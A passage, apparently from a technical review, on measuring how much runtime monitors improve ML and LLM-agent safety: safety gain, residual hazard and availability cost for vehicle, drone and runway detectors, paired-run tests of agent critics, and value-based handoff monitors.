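The 0.800 depends partly on the simulation's design. The car earned mission reward for every frame in which it was moving, and braking ended the episode. Suppose a false alarm stops a car at frame 44 when it would otherwise have driven through all 220 frames. It loses the remaining 176 frames, or 80% of its driving. If it could move off again after 20 frames, it would lose 9%. The frame-level score counts the same false alarm as one frame in 220, about 0.5%.

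A real car would normally drive on after a false alarm, so 0.800 probably overestimates lost service. The frame-level figure is too low because stopping and restarting takes longer than one frame.

The same rule also makes the safety gain look larger. A car that stops at frame 44 because of a false alarm never reaches the pedestrian, so the alarm can count as having prevented an accident. A monitor that braked in the first frame of every run would leave no residual hazard. The simulated car also stopped instantly, so even a very late alarm could prevent a collision.

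Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, did not credit the monitor for such lucky stops. They recorded each simulated crash, then replayed it and let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before the collision. They counted earlier alarms as false. This isolates the monitor's ability to react to the actual danger, but it leaves out the accidents that false alarms can cause on a road through sudden braking.

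For the braking car, a tester could rerun the scene with several restart times and add a monitor that brakes at random moments. If random braking prevented about as many accidents as the original monitor, the original monitor's safety gain would come from driving less, not from detecting anything.

### A drone that needs somewhere to land

In the third system, a drone had to make an emergency landing in a city. *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet, 2022) describes it in more detail. The drone takes a picture from about 50 metres up, and a network labels every pixel with a class such as road, building, tree or low vegetation. Software then lists possible landing sites and ranks them by estimated hazard. To save time, the network works on a reduced version of the picture.

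The monitor reruns the network at full resolution on a small patch around the best site. If it finds any road, car or building there, it rejects the site and moves on to the next. If it rejects every site, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute where it is.

When the tester measured only how well the monitor rejected unsafe sites, its safety gain was 0.805 and its residual hazard 0.195. When the tester compared the sites the drone chose with and without the monitor, the figures were 0.108 and 0.212. There was no availability cost, because a drone in an emergency has no mission left to complete.

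Part of this fall comes from a change of scale. The narrow figures add up to 1, but the unmonitored hazard would be 1 only if every candidate site were unsafe. The 0.805 matches the monitor's average recall in the more detailed paper, so it is the share of unsafe sites that the monitor rejected. At system level, the unmonitored hazard was 0.320, and the monitor removed 34% of it. On a comparable scale, the fall is therefore from 80.5% to 34%, which is still large.

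Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues explain that rejecting a good site can leave the drone with only worse ones. The narrow score does not count such mistakes, and it gives credit for rejecting unsafe sites so far down the list that the drone would never have chosen them.

The detailed results below show how much those wrong rejections matter. Each row is an average over the same 70 pictures, either unmodified or with a simulated fault.

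| Pictures | Unsafe sites rejected | Safe sites rejected | Safety gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 81.6% | 10.5% | 0.144 |
| Changed brightness | 86.3% | 16.5% | 0.144 |
| Shifted pixels | 69.5% | 14.1% | 0.134 |
| Fog | 65.7% | 20.0% | 0.099 |
| Pixel trap (a sensor defect) | 85.8% | 17.0% | 0.087 |
| Motion blur | 94.1% | 50.5% | 0.026 |

With motion blur, the monitor rejected more of the unsafe sites than in any other condition, but it hardly improved the landings because it also rejected half of the safe sites. In fog, it missed a third of the unsafe sites but improved the landings almost four times as much.

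Guerin and colleagues also tried a stricter version, which ran the network ten times to measure uncertainty and rejected a site when the outputs left it unclear whether a pixel belonged to a safe or a forbidden class. With shifted pixels, recall rose from 69.5% to 82.1%, but the share of safe sites rejected rose from 14.1% to 26.7% and the safety gain fell from 0.134 to 0.053. With only 70 pictures, six landings could account for a difference of that size, so it is weak evidence about this fault. Still, the stricter version did no better than the simple one in any of the six conditions and usually did worse.

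The stricter version also took about 42 seconds per picture with shifted pixels, compared with 2.3 seconds for the simple one. The safety gain does not include that delay, since the score depends only on where the drone lands. Guerin and colleagues note that a slow choice can lead to a collision or a loss of power. To include the delay, a tester would have to lower the safety return for every second the drone waits.

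### Runway detection in 2026

Dario and colleagues used the same three measures on their runway detector and counted every error equally, so the detector's hazard without a monitor was its error rate. Their checks of the aircraft's position, the image's brightness and the network's internal values can also run one after another, so that an image has to pass all three. The last two columns below follow from the published measures.

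| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Images rejected | Errors among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0% | 20.2% |
| Internal values | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 10.6% | 18.1% |
| Position and internal values | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 27.7% | 17.6% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 40.8% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors stopped 48% of the errors, but also 39% of the right answers. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, because their combined safety gain is close to the sum of their separate gains. They also consider the loss of availability too high for use in a safety-critical system.

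The evidence that the monitors complement each other is weaker than it looks, because monitors that reject images at random also have gains that nearly add up, as long as they rarely pick the same images. Rejecting 40.8% of the images at random would have stopped errors on 8.2% of all images, only 1.5 percentage points less than the 9.7% stopped by the three monitors together. The check of internal values alone beat random rejection at its own rate by slightly more than 1.5 points, with only a quarter of the rejections.

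Adding the other two checks to the check of internal values stopped errors on a further 5.7% of the images but also rejected right answers on another 24.5%, which is 4.3 right answers lost for each error stopped. Without any monitor, the classifier gave about four right answers for each wrong one, so the extra images that these checks rejected were no more likely to be misclassified than an average image. Anyone who would give up more than 4.3 right answers to prevent one error would still gain from adding the two checks, but would gain about as much from rejecting the same number of images at random.

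The brightness check rejected practically every image in 6 of the 15 combinations of corruption and severity, including heavy noise. That left almost no residual hazard, but the system also lost nearly every right answer. With light noise, right answers made up 68% of the total.

Dario and colleagues find this acceptable because such corruptions are rare, and the average effect would be small. If 2% of all images had light noise, rejecting them would add only about 0.014 to the availability cost. But noise from a faulty camera would affect every image in one landing, and the crew would lose the runway detector for the whole approach. An average over separate images would be the same if those rejections were scattered over many flights.

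Frosted blur, which resembles a view through frosted glass, was more worrying. At medium severity the network was wrong on 38.6% of the images, nearly twice the usual rate, but the brightness check rejected only 19.4% of them and did slightly worse than chance. The check of internal values did no better than chance.

That check did even worse under heavy noise, where only 36% of the answers it rejected were wrong, compared with 82% of all answers. This is probably because it examines the internal values behind each runway the network detects, so it has nothing to examine when the network misses the runway.

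### A driving monitor with readable rules

Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, built a monitor whose rules people can read. It groups driving conditions, such as weather, type of road, time of day and image contrast, and learns in which groups an object detector tends to miss objects. The rules are "fuzzy", meaning that a situation can belong partly to a group. The monitor learned that the detector was unreliable in two of ten groups, one of which was dark, low-contrast pictures of city streets at night.

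The researchers excluded those two groups in advance and tested the monitor on the remaining images. They compared it with three common kinds of classifier and with random alarms. They scored the results twice, once counting any missed object as a hazard and once counting only missed objects in the area directly ahead of the car, where the car might hit them.

| Monitor | Any miss: SG | RH | AC | Hazardous misses: SG | RH | AC |
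|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.202 | 0.194 | 0.236 | 0.0015 | 0.0023 | 0.431 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.185 | 0.290 | 0.208 | 0.0022 | 0.0035 | 0.391 |
| Decision tree | 0.193 | 0.221 | 0.206 | 0.0011 | 0.0038 | 0.396 |
| Neural network | 0.033 | 0.442 | 0.050 | 0.0048 | 0.0009 | 0.769 |
| Fuzzy rules | 0.018 | 0.397 | 0.014 | 0 | 0.0050 | 0.032 |

Salvi and colleagues are right that the fuzzy monitor doesn't make the detector much less available, because it raised an alarm on only 3.2% of the images. They also conclude that it can improve safety, but it prevented none of the hazardous misses and left more hazard than any of the other monitors, including the random one.

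The result doesn't show that the monitor is ineffective either, because the test had too few hazardous misses. About 2,300 images remained in the test, so a hazard of 0.005 corresponds to roughly 11 hazardous misses. A monitor that rejected 3.2% of images at random would also catch none of the 11 about 70% of the time.

In the fuzzy monitor's row, safety gain and availability cost add up to 0.032 in both rounds because the alarms are the same. Only the scoring changes. In the first round, more than half of the alarms count as safety gain. In the second, they all count as lost service because the objects the detector had missed were not in the car's way.

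The table also fails the check from the formulas. Safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same total for every monitor, but in the first round the totals range from 0.396 to 0.475. The monitors can't all have been tested on the same detector errors on the same images, so small differences between the rows mean little.

### Retraining the model changes the result

All three measures describe a particular monitor paired with a particular model. Terrosi and colleagues tested how well a fixed monitor works as developers keep training the model. They paired the same monitor with each of five versions of a neural network that drove a simulated car. The monitor used a laser scanner to detect obstacles and braked before the car reached them.

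In heavier traffic, the second version crashed 0.69 times per kilometre without the monitor and 0.17 times with it. The fifth version crashed 0.51 times per kilometre without the monitor and 0.20 times with it. Although the fifth version drove better without the monitor, the car was less safe with the monitor on than it had been with the second version. Safety gain fell from 0.52 to 0.31 crashes per kilometre, and residual hazard rose from 0.17 to 0.20.

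The better driver had learned to avoid many of the crashes that the monitor could have prevented, and a larger share of the remaining crashes were too difficult for the monitor to prevent. If the engineers had assumed that the monitor would still prevent 75% of crashes, as it did with the second version, they would have expected 0.13 crashes per kilometre.

These cars crashed far too often for the experiment to show how common the problem is on real roads, and Terrosi and colleagues present it only as proof that the problem can happen. The result is still a good reason to measure residual hazard again after every retraining. Safety gain is the wrong figure for comparing versions of a model, because it also falls when the model makes fewer mistakes for the monitor to catch.

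### Who sets the returns

Someone has to decide what counts as dangerous by setting the returns in the formulas, and in these studies the researchers testing the monitor usually did this. Guerin and colleagues scored the ground under the drone 0 for low vegetation, 1 for people, 2 for unidentified background and 3 for trees. People score lower than trees because the drone comes down on a parachute, while a tree may hide something worse. The researchers say that other uses may need other values, and a city council might well disagree with the score for people.

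They also had to decide how much worse a forbidden site is than a poor but permitted one. A site with any road, car or building in it has a hazard of 1. They multiplied the hazard of all other sites by 0.5, so landing entirely on trees counts as half as bad as landing on a road.

That choice can decide whether a monitor appears to help. Suppose that in 100 landings a monitor moves the drone from a road to trees 5 times, and from grass to trees 20 times. If a road has a hazard of 1, grass 0 and trees 0.5, the monitor removes 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 units of hazard and adds 20 × 0.5 = 10, so the drone is safer without it. If trees have a hazard of 0.1, the same 25 moves remove 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 units and add 20 × 0.1 = 2, so the drone is safer with the monitor. The hazard removed equals the hazard added when trees have a hazard of 0.2.

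The team should therefore take the returns from the system's hazard analysis, in which engineers list what can go wrong and how serious it would be, and set them before seeing any results. Ferreira and colleagues list turning a hazard analysis into requirements for a monitor among the field's main open problems, because engineers still lack a good way to do it. If the values remain uncertain, the team can calculate the measures for the whole plausible range. In the drone example, it would only have to decide whether landing in a tree is more or less than a fifth as bad as landing on a road.

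## Comparing runs with and without the intervention

Safety gain is an average, so it can hide what a monitor does to individual runs. A monitor that rescues 10 runs in 100 and spoils 8 has the same net effect as one that rescues 2 and spoils none. A tester can tell them apart only by running the same tasks with the reaction switched off and then on, and comparing the outcomes task by task.

Comparing runs matters most for agents built on language models, which work through a task in steps, such as searching the web, reading a page and giving an answer. An intervention in an agent's run can change every later step, so the tester needs a second run to see the difference. When a monitor rejects a classifier's label, a tester can often work out the effect from a recording instead.

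### Rescued, spoiled and unchanged runs

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, sort the outcomes into a two-by-two table. In one of their experiments, an agent answered 100 questions with and without interventions:

| | Fails with intervention | Succeeds with intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Fails without it | 35 | 7 (rescued) |
| Succeeds without it | 11 (spoiled) | 47 |

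The interventions rescued 7 runs and spoiled 11, so success fell from 58% to 54%.

The recovery rate r is the share of failing runs that the intervention rescues, here 7 of 42, or 17%. The disruption rate d is the share of succeeding runs that it spoils, 11 of 58, or 19%. If p is the share of runs that fail without the intervention, rescued runs make up p·r of the total and spoiled runs (1 − p)·d, so

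change in success = p·r − (1 − p)·d.

In the example this is 0.07 − 0.11 = −0.04. The change is positive when p·r is larger than (1 − p)·d, which rearranges to

p > d/(r + d).

At these rates, the interventions would have helped only if the agent had failed on more than 53% of the questions, but it failed on 42%.

The formula is exact for the table used to calculate r and d. Applying those rates to a different set of tasks gives a prediction, and Zhang and Chang (2026), in *Component Replacement in LLM Agents*, warn against assuming that the rates carry over.

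### An accurate critic that made agents worse

Vasudev and colleagues trained a critic, a small language model that estimates after each step how likely the run is to fail. Its AUROC was 0.94 on held-out examples, although these came from only 21 tasks. When this estimate exceeded 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or left the action in place and added a warning. The researchers tested both responses with raw and recalibrated probabilities, for four versions in total, and allowed at most three interventions per run.

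They tested three agents on three benchmarks, usually running each task three times. They used 100 HotPotQA questions, which require facts from several documents; 30 GAIA assistant tasks, which need web browsing and other tools; and 202 ALFWorld tasks, which are household chores in a simulation. The last two columns show the change in success rate, in percentage points, for the best and worst of the four versions.

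| Benchmark | Agent | Success without critic | Best version | Worst version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | −2.3 | −7.3 |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 0.0 | −3.6 |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | −26.0 | −29.3 |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | −4.4 | −10.0 |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | −3.3 | −11.1 |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | −30.0 | −34.5 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | +2.8 | +1.1 |
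| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | +1.1 | −1.3 |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | +0.5 | −0.8 |

On HotPotQA and GAIA, none of the 24 combinations of agent, benchmark and version scored higher than the agent alone. MiniMax's scores fell too much for chance to be a plausible explanation. The GAIA figures for the other two agents are less certain, because each run has 30 tasks and a single task changes the score by 3.3 points.

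The evidence for the gain on ALFWorld is weak. Successes rose from 35 to 52 in 606 runs, and the researchers report a p-value of 0.014 from a one-sided test. They compared four versions, and their correction for multiple comparisons requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.0125. If 0.014 is the uncorrected figure, as it appears to be, the result narrowly misses that threshold. The researchers treat the gain as directional evidence.

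The number of interventions does not explain why the agents reacted so differently. With raw probabilities, the critic intervened about 2.8 times per task with MiniMax and 2.5 times with GLM. Undoing actions at those rates lowered MiniMax's HotPotQA score by 26 points but did not lower GLM's.

### How an accurate alarm can still do harm

Jain and Vedam (2026) show in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* how detection affects the two rates when the system responds to an alarm by restarting the run. Suppose a restarted run succeeds with probability s, regardless of what happened in the first attempt. The system rescues a failing run only if the monitor catches it and the restart succeeds, so r is the monitor's recall times s. It spoils a succeeding run if the monitor raises a false alarm and the restart fails, so d is the false-positive rate times (1 − s).

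For an agent that succeeds half the time and a monitor with 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate, the effect of restarting flagged runs depends on how often restarts succeed. If they never succeed, the agent's success rate falls by 5 percentage points. If they succeed 10% of the time, it doesn't change, and if they succeed 80% of the time, it rises by 35 points. The monitor's accuracy is 90% in all three cases. Detection metrics don't include the restart success rate, s, which has to be measured by restarting flagged runs.

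Vasudev and colleagues also looked for an explanation in the critic itself. They trained versions with 14 billion parameters instead of 0.6 billion, and none had a higher overall AUROC. They then varied the alarm threshold for Qwen on HotPotQA, using the undo reaction and recalibrated probabilities:

| Threshold | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | No critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 51% | 43% | 51% | 54% | 52% | 48% | 57% |

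Every threshold in the sweep did worse than running without the critic. The differences between thresholds are too small and irregular to show which is best. The 0.6 threshold scored 51% in the sweep and 54.7% in the main experiment.

Next, they replaced the critic with random interventions at the same rate. Success was 49%, compared with 51% for the critic at its usual threshold. This difference is well within the noise, so the test gives no good evidence that the critic's timing was better than random. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) reports a similar result for agents whose tools fail without an error message. Correctly timed warnings were only 0.88 points ahead of the same warnings delivered at the next available step, with a 95% interval from −4.39 to 6.14.

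Finally, the researchers calculated how much a perfect critic could raise the success rate by intervening only in runs that would otherwise fail. Such a critic spoils no runs, so its gain equals the share of runs rescued. Subtracting the observed change in success rate from that gain gives the share of runs that the actual intervention spoiled. The figures below are for the undo reaction with recalibrated probabilities on HotPotQA, and the last two columns are calculated from the published results.

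| Agent | Failure rate | Gain with perfect prediction | Spoiled, share of all runs | Failure rate needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 43% | 7.7 points | 10.0% | 50% |
| GLM-4.7 | 30% | 4.7 points | 6.3% | 36% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 36% | 4.0 points | 30.0% | 81% |

Perfect prediction would turn a loss into a gain for all three agents, so detection matters. But the gain would be only 4 to 8 points, because undoing one action rescued few failing runs. For a larger gain, developers would need a better response to the alarm.

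A more detailed warning is not reliably better. When the agent's own model wrote an explanation to replace the standard warning, Qwen's success rate rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below its baseline, while MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%.

Changing what a restart keeps has worked in at least one case. Zhang and Chang describe RestartSmart, which restarts a coding agent after an alarm but lets it look at the edits from the abandoned attempt. It raised the success rate from 66.6% to 71.8%, while restarting from nothing raised it only to 66.8%. An agent that fails on a third of its tasks gains from intervention only if the recovery rate is more than twice the disruption rate. RestartSmart's gain shows that intervention can help even an agent that usually succeeds.

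### Harm in the first two steps

Vasudev and colleagues traced every spoiled run they observed on HotPotQA to the first two steps. In these cases, the agent alone would have succeeded almost immediately. One question asked which star of *Roseanne* is in *Scream 2*. The agent gave the right name at once without the critic, but with the critic, an intervention set off a search, which set off another intervention, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. The share of HotPotQA runs in which MiniMax gave no answer rose from 3.3% without the critic to 46.1% with it.

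The researchers therefore recommend not intervening before the third step, which they estimate recovers 2 to 3 points. In tests with Qwen on HotPotQA, waiting until after the fifth step to intervene gave 53%, about the same as the critic's best threshold.

The same delay removed the benefit on ALFWorld. When interventions were allowed only after the fifth step, Qwen's success rate was 4.3% with undoing and 5.8% with warnings, compared with 5.8% for the agent alone. ALFWorld's household tasks take many steps, so an early intervention rarely interrupts a finished answer and leaves more time to recover. A minimum-step rule needs its own paired test on the tasks where it will be used.

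### What a 50-task pilot can predict

A developer would like to know whether intervention will help before switching it on everywhere. Vasudev and colleagues propose a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks to estimate p, r and d. In their own pilot, Qwen attempted 50 ALFWorld tasks, with p = 0.89, r = 0.12 and d = 0.56. The break-even failure rate is 0.56/(0.12 + 0.56) = 0.82, which is below 0.89, so the formula predicts a gain:

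0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 ≈ +0.045.

The full evaluation did show a gain, but a smaller one. Its 202 tasks were also harder, with a failure rate of 0.94. Putting that rate into the formula with the pilot's r and d gives

0.94 × 0.12 − 0.06 × 0.56 ≈ +0.08,

or 8 points, when the best version gained 2.8. The two undo versions gained 2.1 and 1.1. The pilot's rates evidently did not carry over. One likely reason is that harder tasks are also harder to rescue, so r falls as p rises.

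The disruption rate was especially uncertain because the agent failed 89% of the time, leaving few successes to disrupt. The published percentages are consistent with 150 runs, three for each task, in which the interventions turned 9 of 16 successes into failures and 16 of 134 failures into successes. That gives a disruption rate of 56%, with a 95% interval from about 30% to 80%. A single pass through the 50 tasks would have contained only five or six successes.

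Intervention helps when it rescues more runs than it spoils, which depends on how many runs fail or succeed without it as well as on the recovery rate r and the disruption rate d. In these counts, d was nearly five times r, yet the interventions rescued more runs than they spoiled because there were eight times as many failures as successes. The paper sometimes treats d being smaller than r as the condition for intervention to help, but the two conditions are equivalent only when half of the runs fail. It also advises choosing between finished runs instead of intervening whenever d is larger than r, which would have ruled out the intervention its own pilot supported.

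An appendix lists 58 recoveries and 13 disruptions for GLM across HotPotQA and GAIA. If each were one paired run, GLM would have gained about 14 points, but the main results show no gain on either benchmark. A team that copies the method should publish the four cells of the table, since readers can calculate everything else from them.

### Why the comparison needs a plain rerun

Language-model agents are partly random, so two ordinary runs of the same task can end differently. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on the same 500 tasks. The success rate of an unchanged agent varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between runs, even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. For one agent, the average chance of solving a task was 34.4% in a single attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% in all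 five.

Retrying alone can therefore look like recovery. *VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent up to five attempts at HotPotQA questions, with no feedback between them, and its success rate rose from 36% to 50%. When the agent also received written reflections on its earlier failures, its final success rate was 49%.

Two identical runs without any intervention would thus also put some tasks in the "rescued" and "spoiled" cells. A tester can measure how many by running the unmodified agent a second time. Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, did this for a simulated robot arm. On the one task where their correction clearly helped, these were the rates:

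| | Failing runs rescued | Succeeding runs spoiled | Change in success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | 63.5% | 29.1% | +13.5 points |
| Plain rerun | 43.2% | 36.8% | 0 |

About two-thirds of the apparent recovery rate came from chance. The correction also disrupted fewer runs than a rerun did, so it would be wrong to blame it for harm based on its 29.1% disruption rate alone.

The control does not alter the net change of 13.5 points, because two identical runs are equally likely to succeed, so on average a rerun rescues as many runs as it spoils. The net change is enough for a developer deciding only whether to switch the correction on, but a developer who wants to know what the correction contributes, or to apply r and d elsewhere, also needs the rerun.

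Vasudev and colleagues do not report a rerun control, but they ran each baseline several times, which allows a rough estimate of what a rerun would do. With Qwen on HotPotQA, one attempt succeeded on 57% of tasks and the better of two succeeded on 68%. If both were ordinary runs, a rerun would rescue 11 tasks in 100 and spoil about 11. A smaller comparison in the paper suggests about 5. The 7 rescued and 11 spoiled runs in the first table could therefore be mostly ordinary variation. Ordinary variation explains less of the MiniMax result, because the interventions spoiled 30 runs in 100 and a rerun would spoil about 11.

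Another way to reduce the noise is to copy a run at the moment of decision and continue it both ways. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with an ALFWorld agent in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, with random sampling switched off. Both copies had the same history, so differences in the earlier steps could not affect the comparison. Their selective policy rescued 11 of 300 runs and spoiled 2, raising the success rate by 3 percentage points. This method works only if the tester can save and restore the environment exactly, which is rarely possible with a live website or a physical robot.

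### How many tasks the test needs

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) names McNemar's test as the standard way to compare two classifiers on the same items, and the test works equally well for paired runs. It uses only the tasks whose outcome changed. If the intervention made no difference overall, each of these tasks would be as likely to be rescued as spoiled. For the 7 rescued and 11 spoiled runs in the first table, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance 48% of the time. For the pilot's 16 and 9, the chance is 23% if all 150 runs are treated as independent, so the pilot did not establish a gain either.

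The number of changed outcomes matters more than the number of tasks. If all the changes are in the same direction, it takes six to reach significance at the usual 5% level. *SudoBench* (2026), a benchmark with 45 paired scenarios per comparison, therefore reports the sensitivity of its tests in terms of the number of scenarios whose outcomes change.

For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 5% level, the approximate number of tasks is

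N ≈ 7.85 × (share of tasks whose outcome changes) / (net change in success)².

On HotPotQA, the undo reaction changed the outcome of about 34% of MiniMax's tasks, with a net effect of −26 points. About 40 tasks would be enough to detect a harm that large. Detecting the pilot's apparent gain of 4.7 points, with 17% of outcomes changing, would take about 600 tasks, and detecting Qwen's 2.3-point loss on HotPotQA would take about 2,500. A 50-task pilot is therefore a reasonable check for severe harm, which is the main use Vasudev and colleagues claim for it, but it is far too small to confirm a modest gain.

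Estimates from even a few hundred pairs can be inaccurate. Sheng and colleagues estimated r and d from 324 pairs per task and used them to predict the net effect in the remaining 648. The errors ranged from −7.9 to +2.3 points. On one task, the correction was clearly below break-even in the first 324 pairs but almost exactly at break-even across all 972.

Pairing the runs reduces the amount of data needed to compare them. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared 40 pairs of language models and found that the paired test typically needed less than half as many questions as a formula for separate samples called for.

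Running each task several times also helps, because it averages out the agent's randomness. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that this randomness usually adds more noise to a paired comparison than the choice of questions does. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports a power analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues in which detecting a gain of 2 points takes about 9 runs of each of the 500 coding tasks, and detecting a gain of 1 point takes about 36.

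All runs of one task share its difficulty, so repeated runs can't fully replace new tasks. The analysis must group runs by task, for instance by resampling whole tasks to calculate a confidence interval. In the experiment by Xiao and colleagues, which had 300 runs from 75 tasks, the intervention rescued 11 runs and spoiled 2. Their test by task gave a p-value of 0.034, while treating every run as independent would give about 0.02.

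A tester should also check how many runs produced each apparent gain. Jain and Vedam replayed recorded runs of a coding agent and found that restarting after 16 of 30 model calls raised success by 2.29 points. The whole gain came from one failed attempt on one task, and the same rule lowered a second model's success by 42 points. When successes are rare, the tester should choose the pilot's size by how many successes it will contain. Measuring a disruption rate to within about 10 points takes roughly 100 baseline successes. At the 5.8% success rate of the full ALFWorld test, that requires about 1,700 runs without the intervention and as many with it.

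## Predicting the benefit of intervening instead of the risk of failure

Most monitors for agents estimate how likely a run is to fail if nobody intervenes. The effect of intervening also depends on how the run would go afterwards, which can differ between two runs with the same risk.

Suppose two software agents are each 95% likely to fail. One keeps rereading the same two files, and a stronger model could easily finish its task. The other has deleted the only copy of a file it needs, so a stronger model would probably fail too. Handing the task to the stronger model makes sense only for the first agent, but a monitor that outputs just the risk of failure gives both the same score. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) therefore train monitors to predict the value of intervening.

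### Intervention advantage

Let h be the history of a run up to the moment of decision, and let Q_a(h) be the average utility the system can expect from taking action a at that point, costs included. The intervention advantage of an action i is

τ_i(h) = Q_i(h) − Q_continue(h).

For the two agents, let a success be worth 1, a failure −1 and quitting 0, and let a handoff cost 0.05. Suppose a handoff succeeds 90% of the time for the looping agent and 5% of the time for the other. The expected utilities are then:

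| | Looping agent | Agent that deleted the file | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Hand off | 0.75 | −0.95 | −0.10 |
| Quit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The handoff has an advantage of 1.65 for the looping agent. For the agent that deleted its file, the advantage is −0.05, because the handoff changes nothing and carries a 0.05 penalty. If the system could only continue or hand off, the sign of the advantage would determine the choice. Since it can also quit, it has to compare the values of all three actions, and quitting is best for the agent that deleted its file.

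### When a score is enough for the decision

Zhang and colleagues call a score sufficient if some rule that uses only the score picks a best action in every state that occurs. With two actions, the score must determine whether the advantage is positive or negative. If the advantage is zero, either action is fine.

When a score g is not sufficient, even the best rule based on it loses some value:

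Gap(g) = E[max_a Q_a(h)] − E[max_a E[Q_a(h) | g(h)]].

This is the value of choosing the best action in each state, minus the value of choosing the best single action for all states that share a score. If the two agents in the example are equally common, a system that can distinguish them hands off the looping agent's task and quits the other, for an average of 0.375. A system that has only the 95% score does best by quitting both, for an average of 0. More training data cannot shrink this gap of 0.375, because the calculation already uses exact averages.

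Recalibration doesn't help either. Let T be a strictly increasing function that turns scores into better probabilities, and let t be any threshold. Then

T(g(h)) > T(t) exactly when g(h) > t,

so {h : T(g(h)) > T(t)} = {h : g(h) > t}.

Any threshold rule applied to recalibrated scores could have been applied to the original scores with a different threshold. Recalibration still matters when a system calculates its threshold from the losses assigned to each outcome, since that calculation needs true probabilities. But recalibration cannot separate two states that had the same score.

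### Running every action from the same point

Training a monitor to estimate the value of an intervention requires the outcomes of actions the system did not take, but an ordinary log contains only the outcome of the action it did take. Zhang and colleagues obtained the missing outcomes in ALFWorld's simulated household tasks by replaying a recorded run to a chosen point and checking that every step matched the original. From that point, they separately tried letting the agent continue, handing control to the simulator's built-in expert planner, and ending the run. They used the results as training labels. In use, the monitor picks one action based only on the history, without trial runs.

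They ran each branch once, so luck affects the labels. When they repeated the branches five times from 72 ALFWorld test points, the best action changed at 4.2% of them, mostly where two actions were nearly equal.

They measured regret, which is the utility of the best recorded action minus the utility of the action the system chose, averaged over test points. In the main comparison, they changed only what the model learned to predict, keeping the same 26 input features, learning method and threshold-setting procedure. They then repeated the comparison with decision points spread evenly over each run.

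| What the model learned to predict | Regret, main test | Regret, points spread over the run |
|---|---|---|
| Whether continuing fails | 0.513 | 0.295 |
| Utility of continuing | 0.451 | 0.245 |
| Whether the intervention succeeds | 0.124 | 0.081 |
| Intervention advantage | 0.152 | 0.148 |
| Utility of intervening | 0.094 | 0.098 |
| Utility of continuing and of intervening | 0.069 | 0.095 |

The last row uses two predictions and a different decision rule, so it is not a pure change of label.

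Advantage was not the best target because the system could also quit. A handoff with an advantage of 0.5 might raise the expected utility from 0.2 to 0.7, or from −0.9 to −0.4, in which case quitting is better. The utility of intervening leaves out the value of continuing, but that did little harm here because the agent would usually also fail the tasks the expert couldn't save.

Part of the 0.513 regret comes from poorly chosen thresholds. Each of the 26 experiments in the main test had only 4 to 20 points for choosing them. When Zhang and colleagues used the test outcomes to choose thresholds for a failure score, which gave it an unfair advantage, its regret was 0.275. In the same comparison, a single score trained on intervention outcomes reached 0.229 without that advantage. The failure score also did better in the second test, which had about 60 points per experiment for choosing thresholds.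 The training target clearly matters, but the main test probably makes a failure score look less informative than it is.

### Better calibration without better decisions

Among test points with a failure score above 0.7, handing off was the best action for 46% and quitting was best for 48%. The two groups' scores were intermixed, so no threshold could separate them.

Zhang and colleagues then recalibrated the agent's stated confidence with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve that maps scores to probabilities. Calibration error, the average difference between predicted and actual frequencies, fell from 0.463 to 0.006, but regret was still 0.318 after they chose new thresholds.

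Isotonic regression made matters worse, raising regret from 0.358 to 0.462 with the learned failure score. It fits a step function instead of a smooth curve, so it can give different scores the same value, and a threshold can then no longer separate them.

### Handing off to a real model

The expert planner is an idealised helper, so for a more realistic test, Zhang and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to take over from two much smaller models on 300 unseen ALFWorld tasks. They set a penalty of 0.05 for a handoff and 0.01 for each step.

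| Policy | Handed off | Succeeded | Failed | Quit | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never intervene | 0% | 24% | 76% | 0% | −0.719 |
| Always hand off | 100% | 40% | 60% | 0% | −0.391 |
| Act on predicted failure | 48% | 37% | 36% | 27% | −0.146 |
| Act on predicted value | 35% | 45% | 27% | 28% | 0.020 |

The value-based policy succeeded more often than handing off every task, presumably because the small models finish some tasks on which GPT-5.4 fails.

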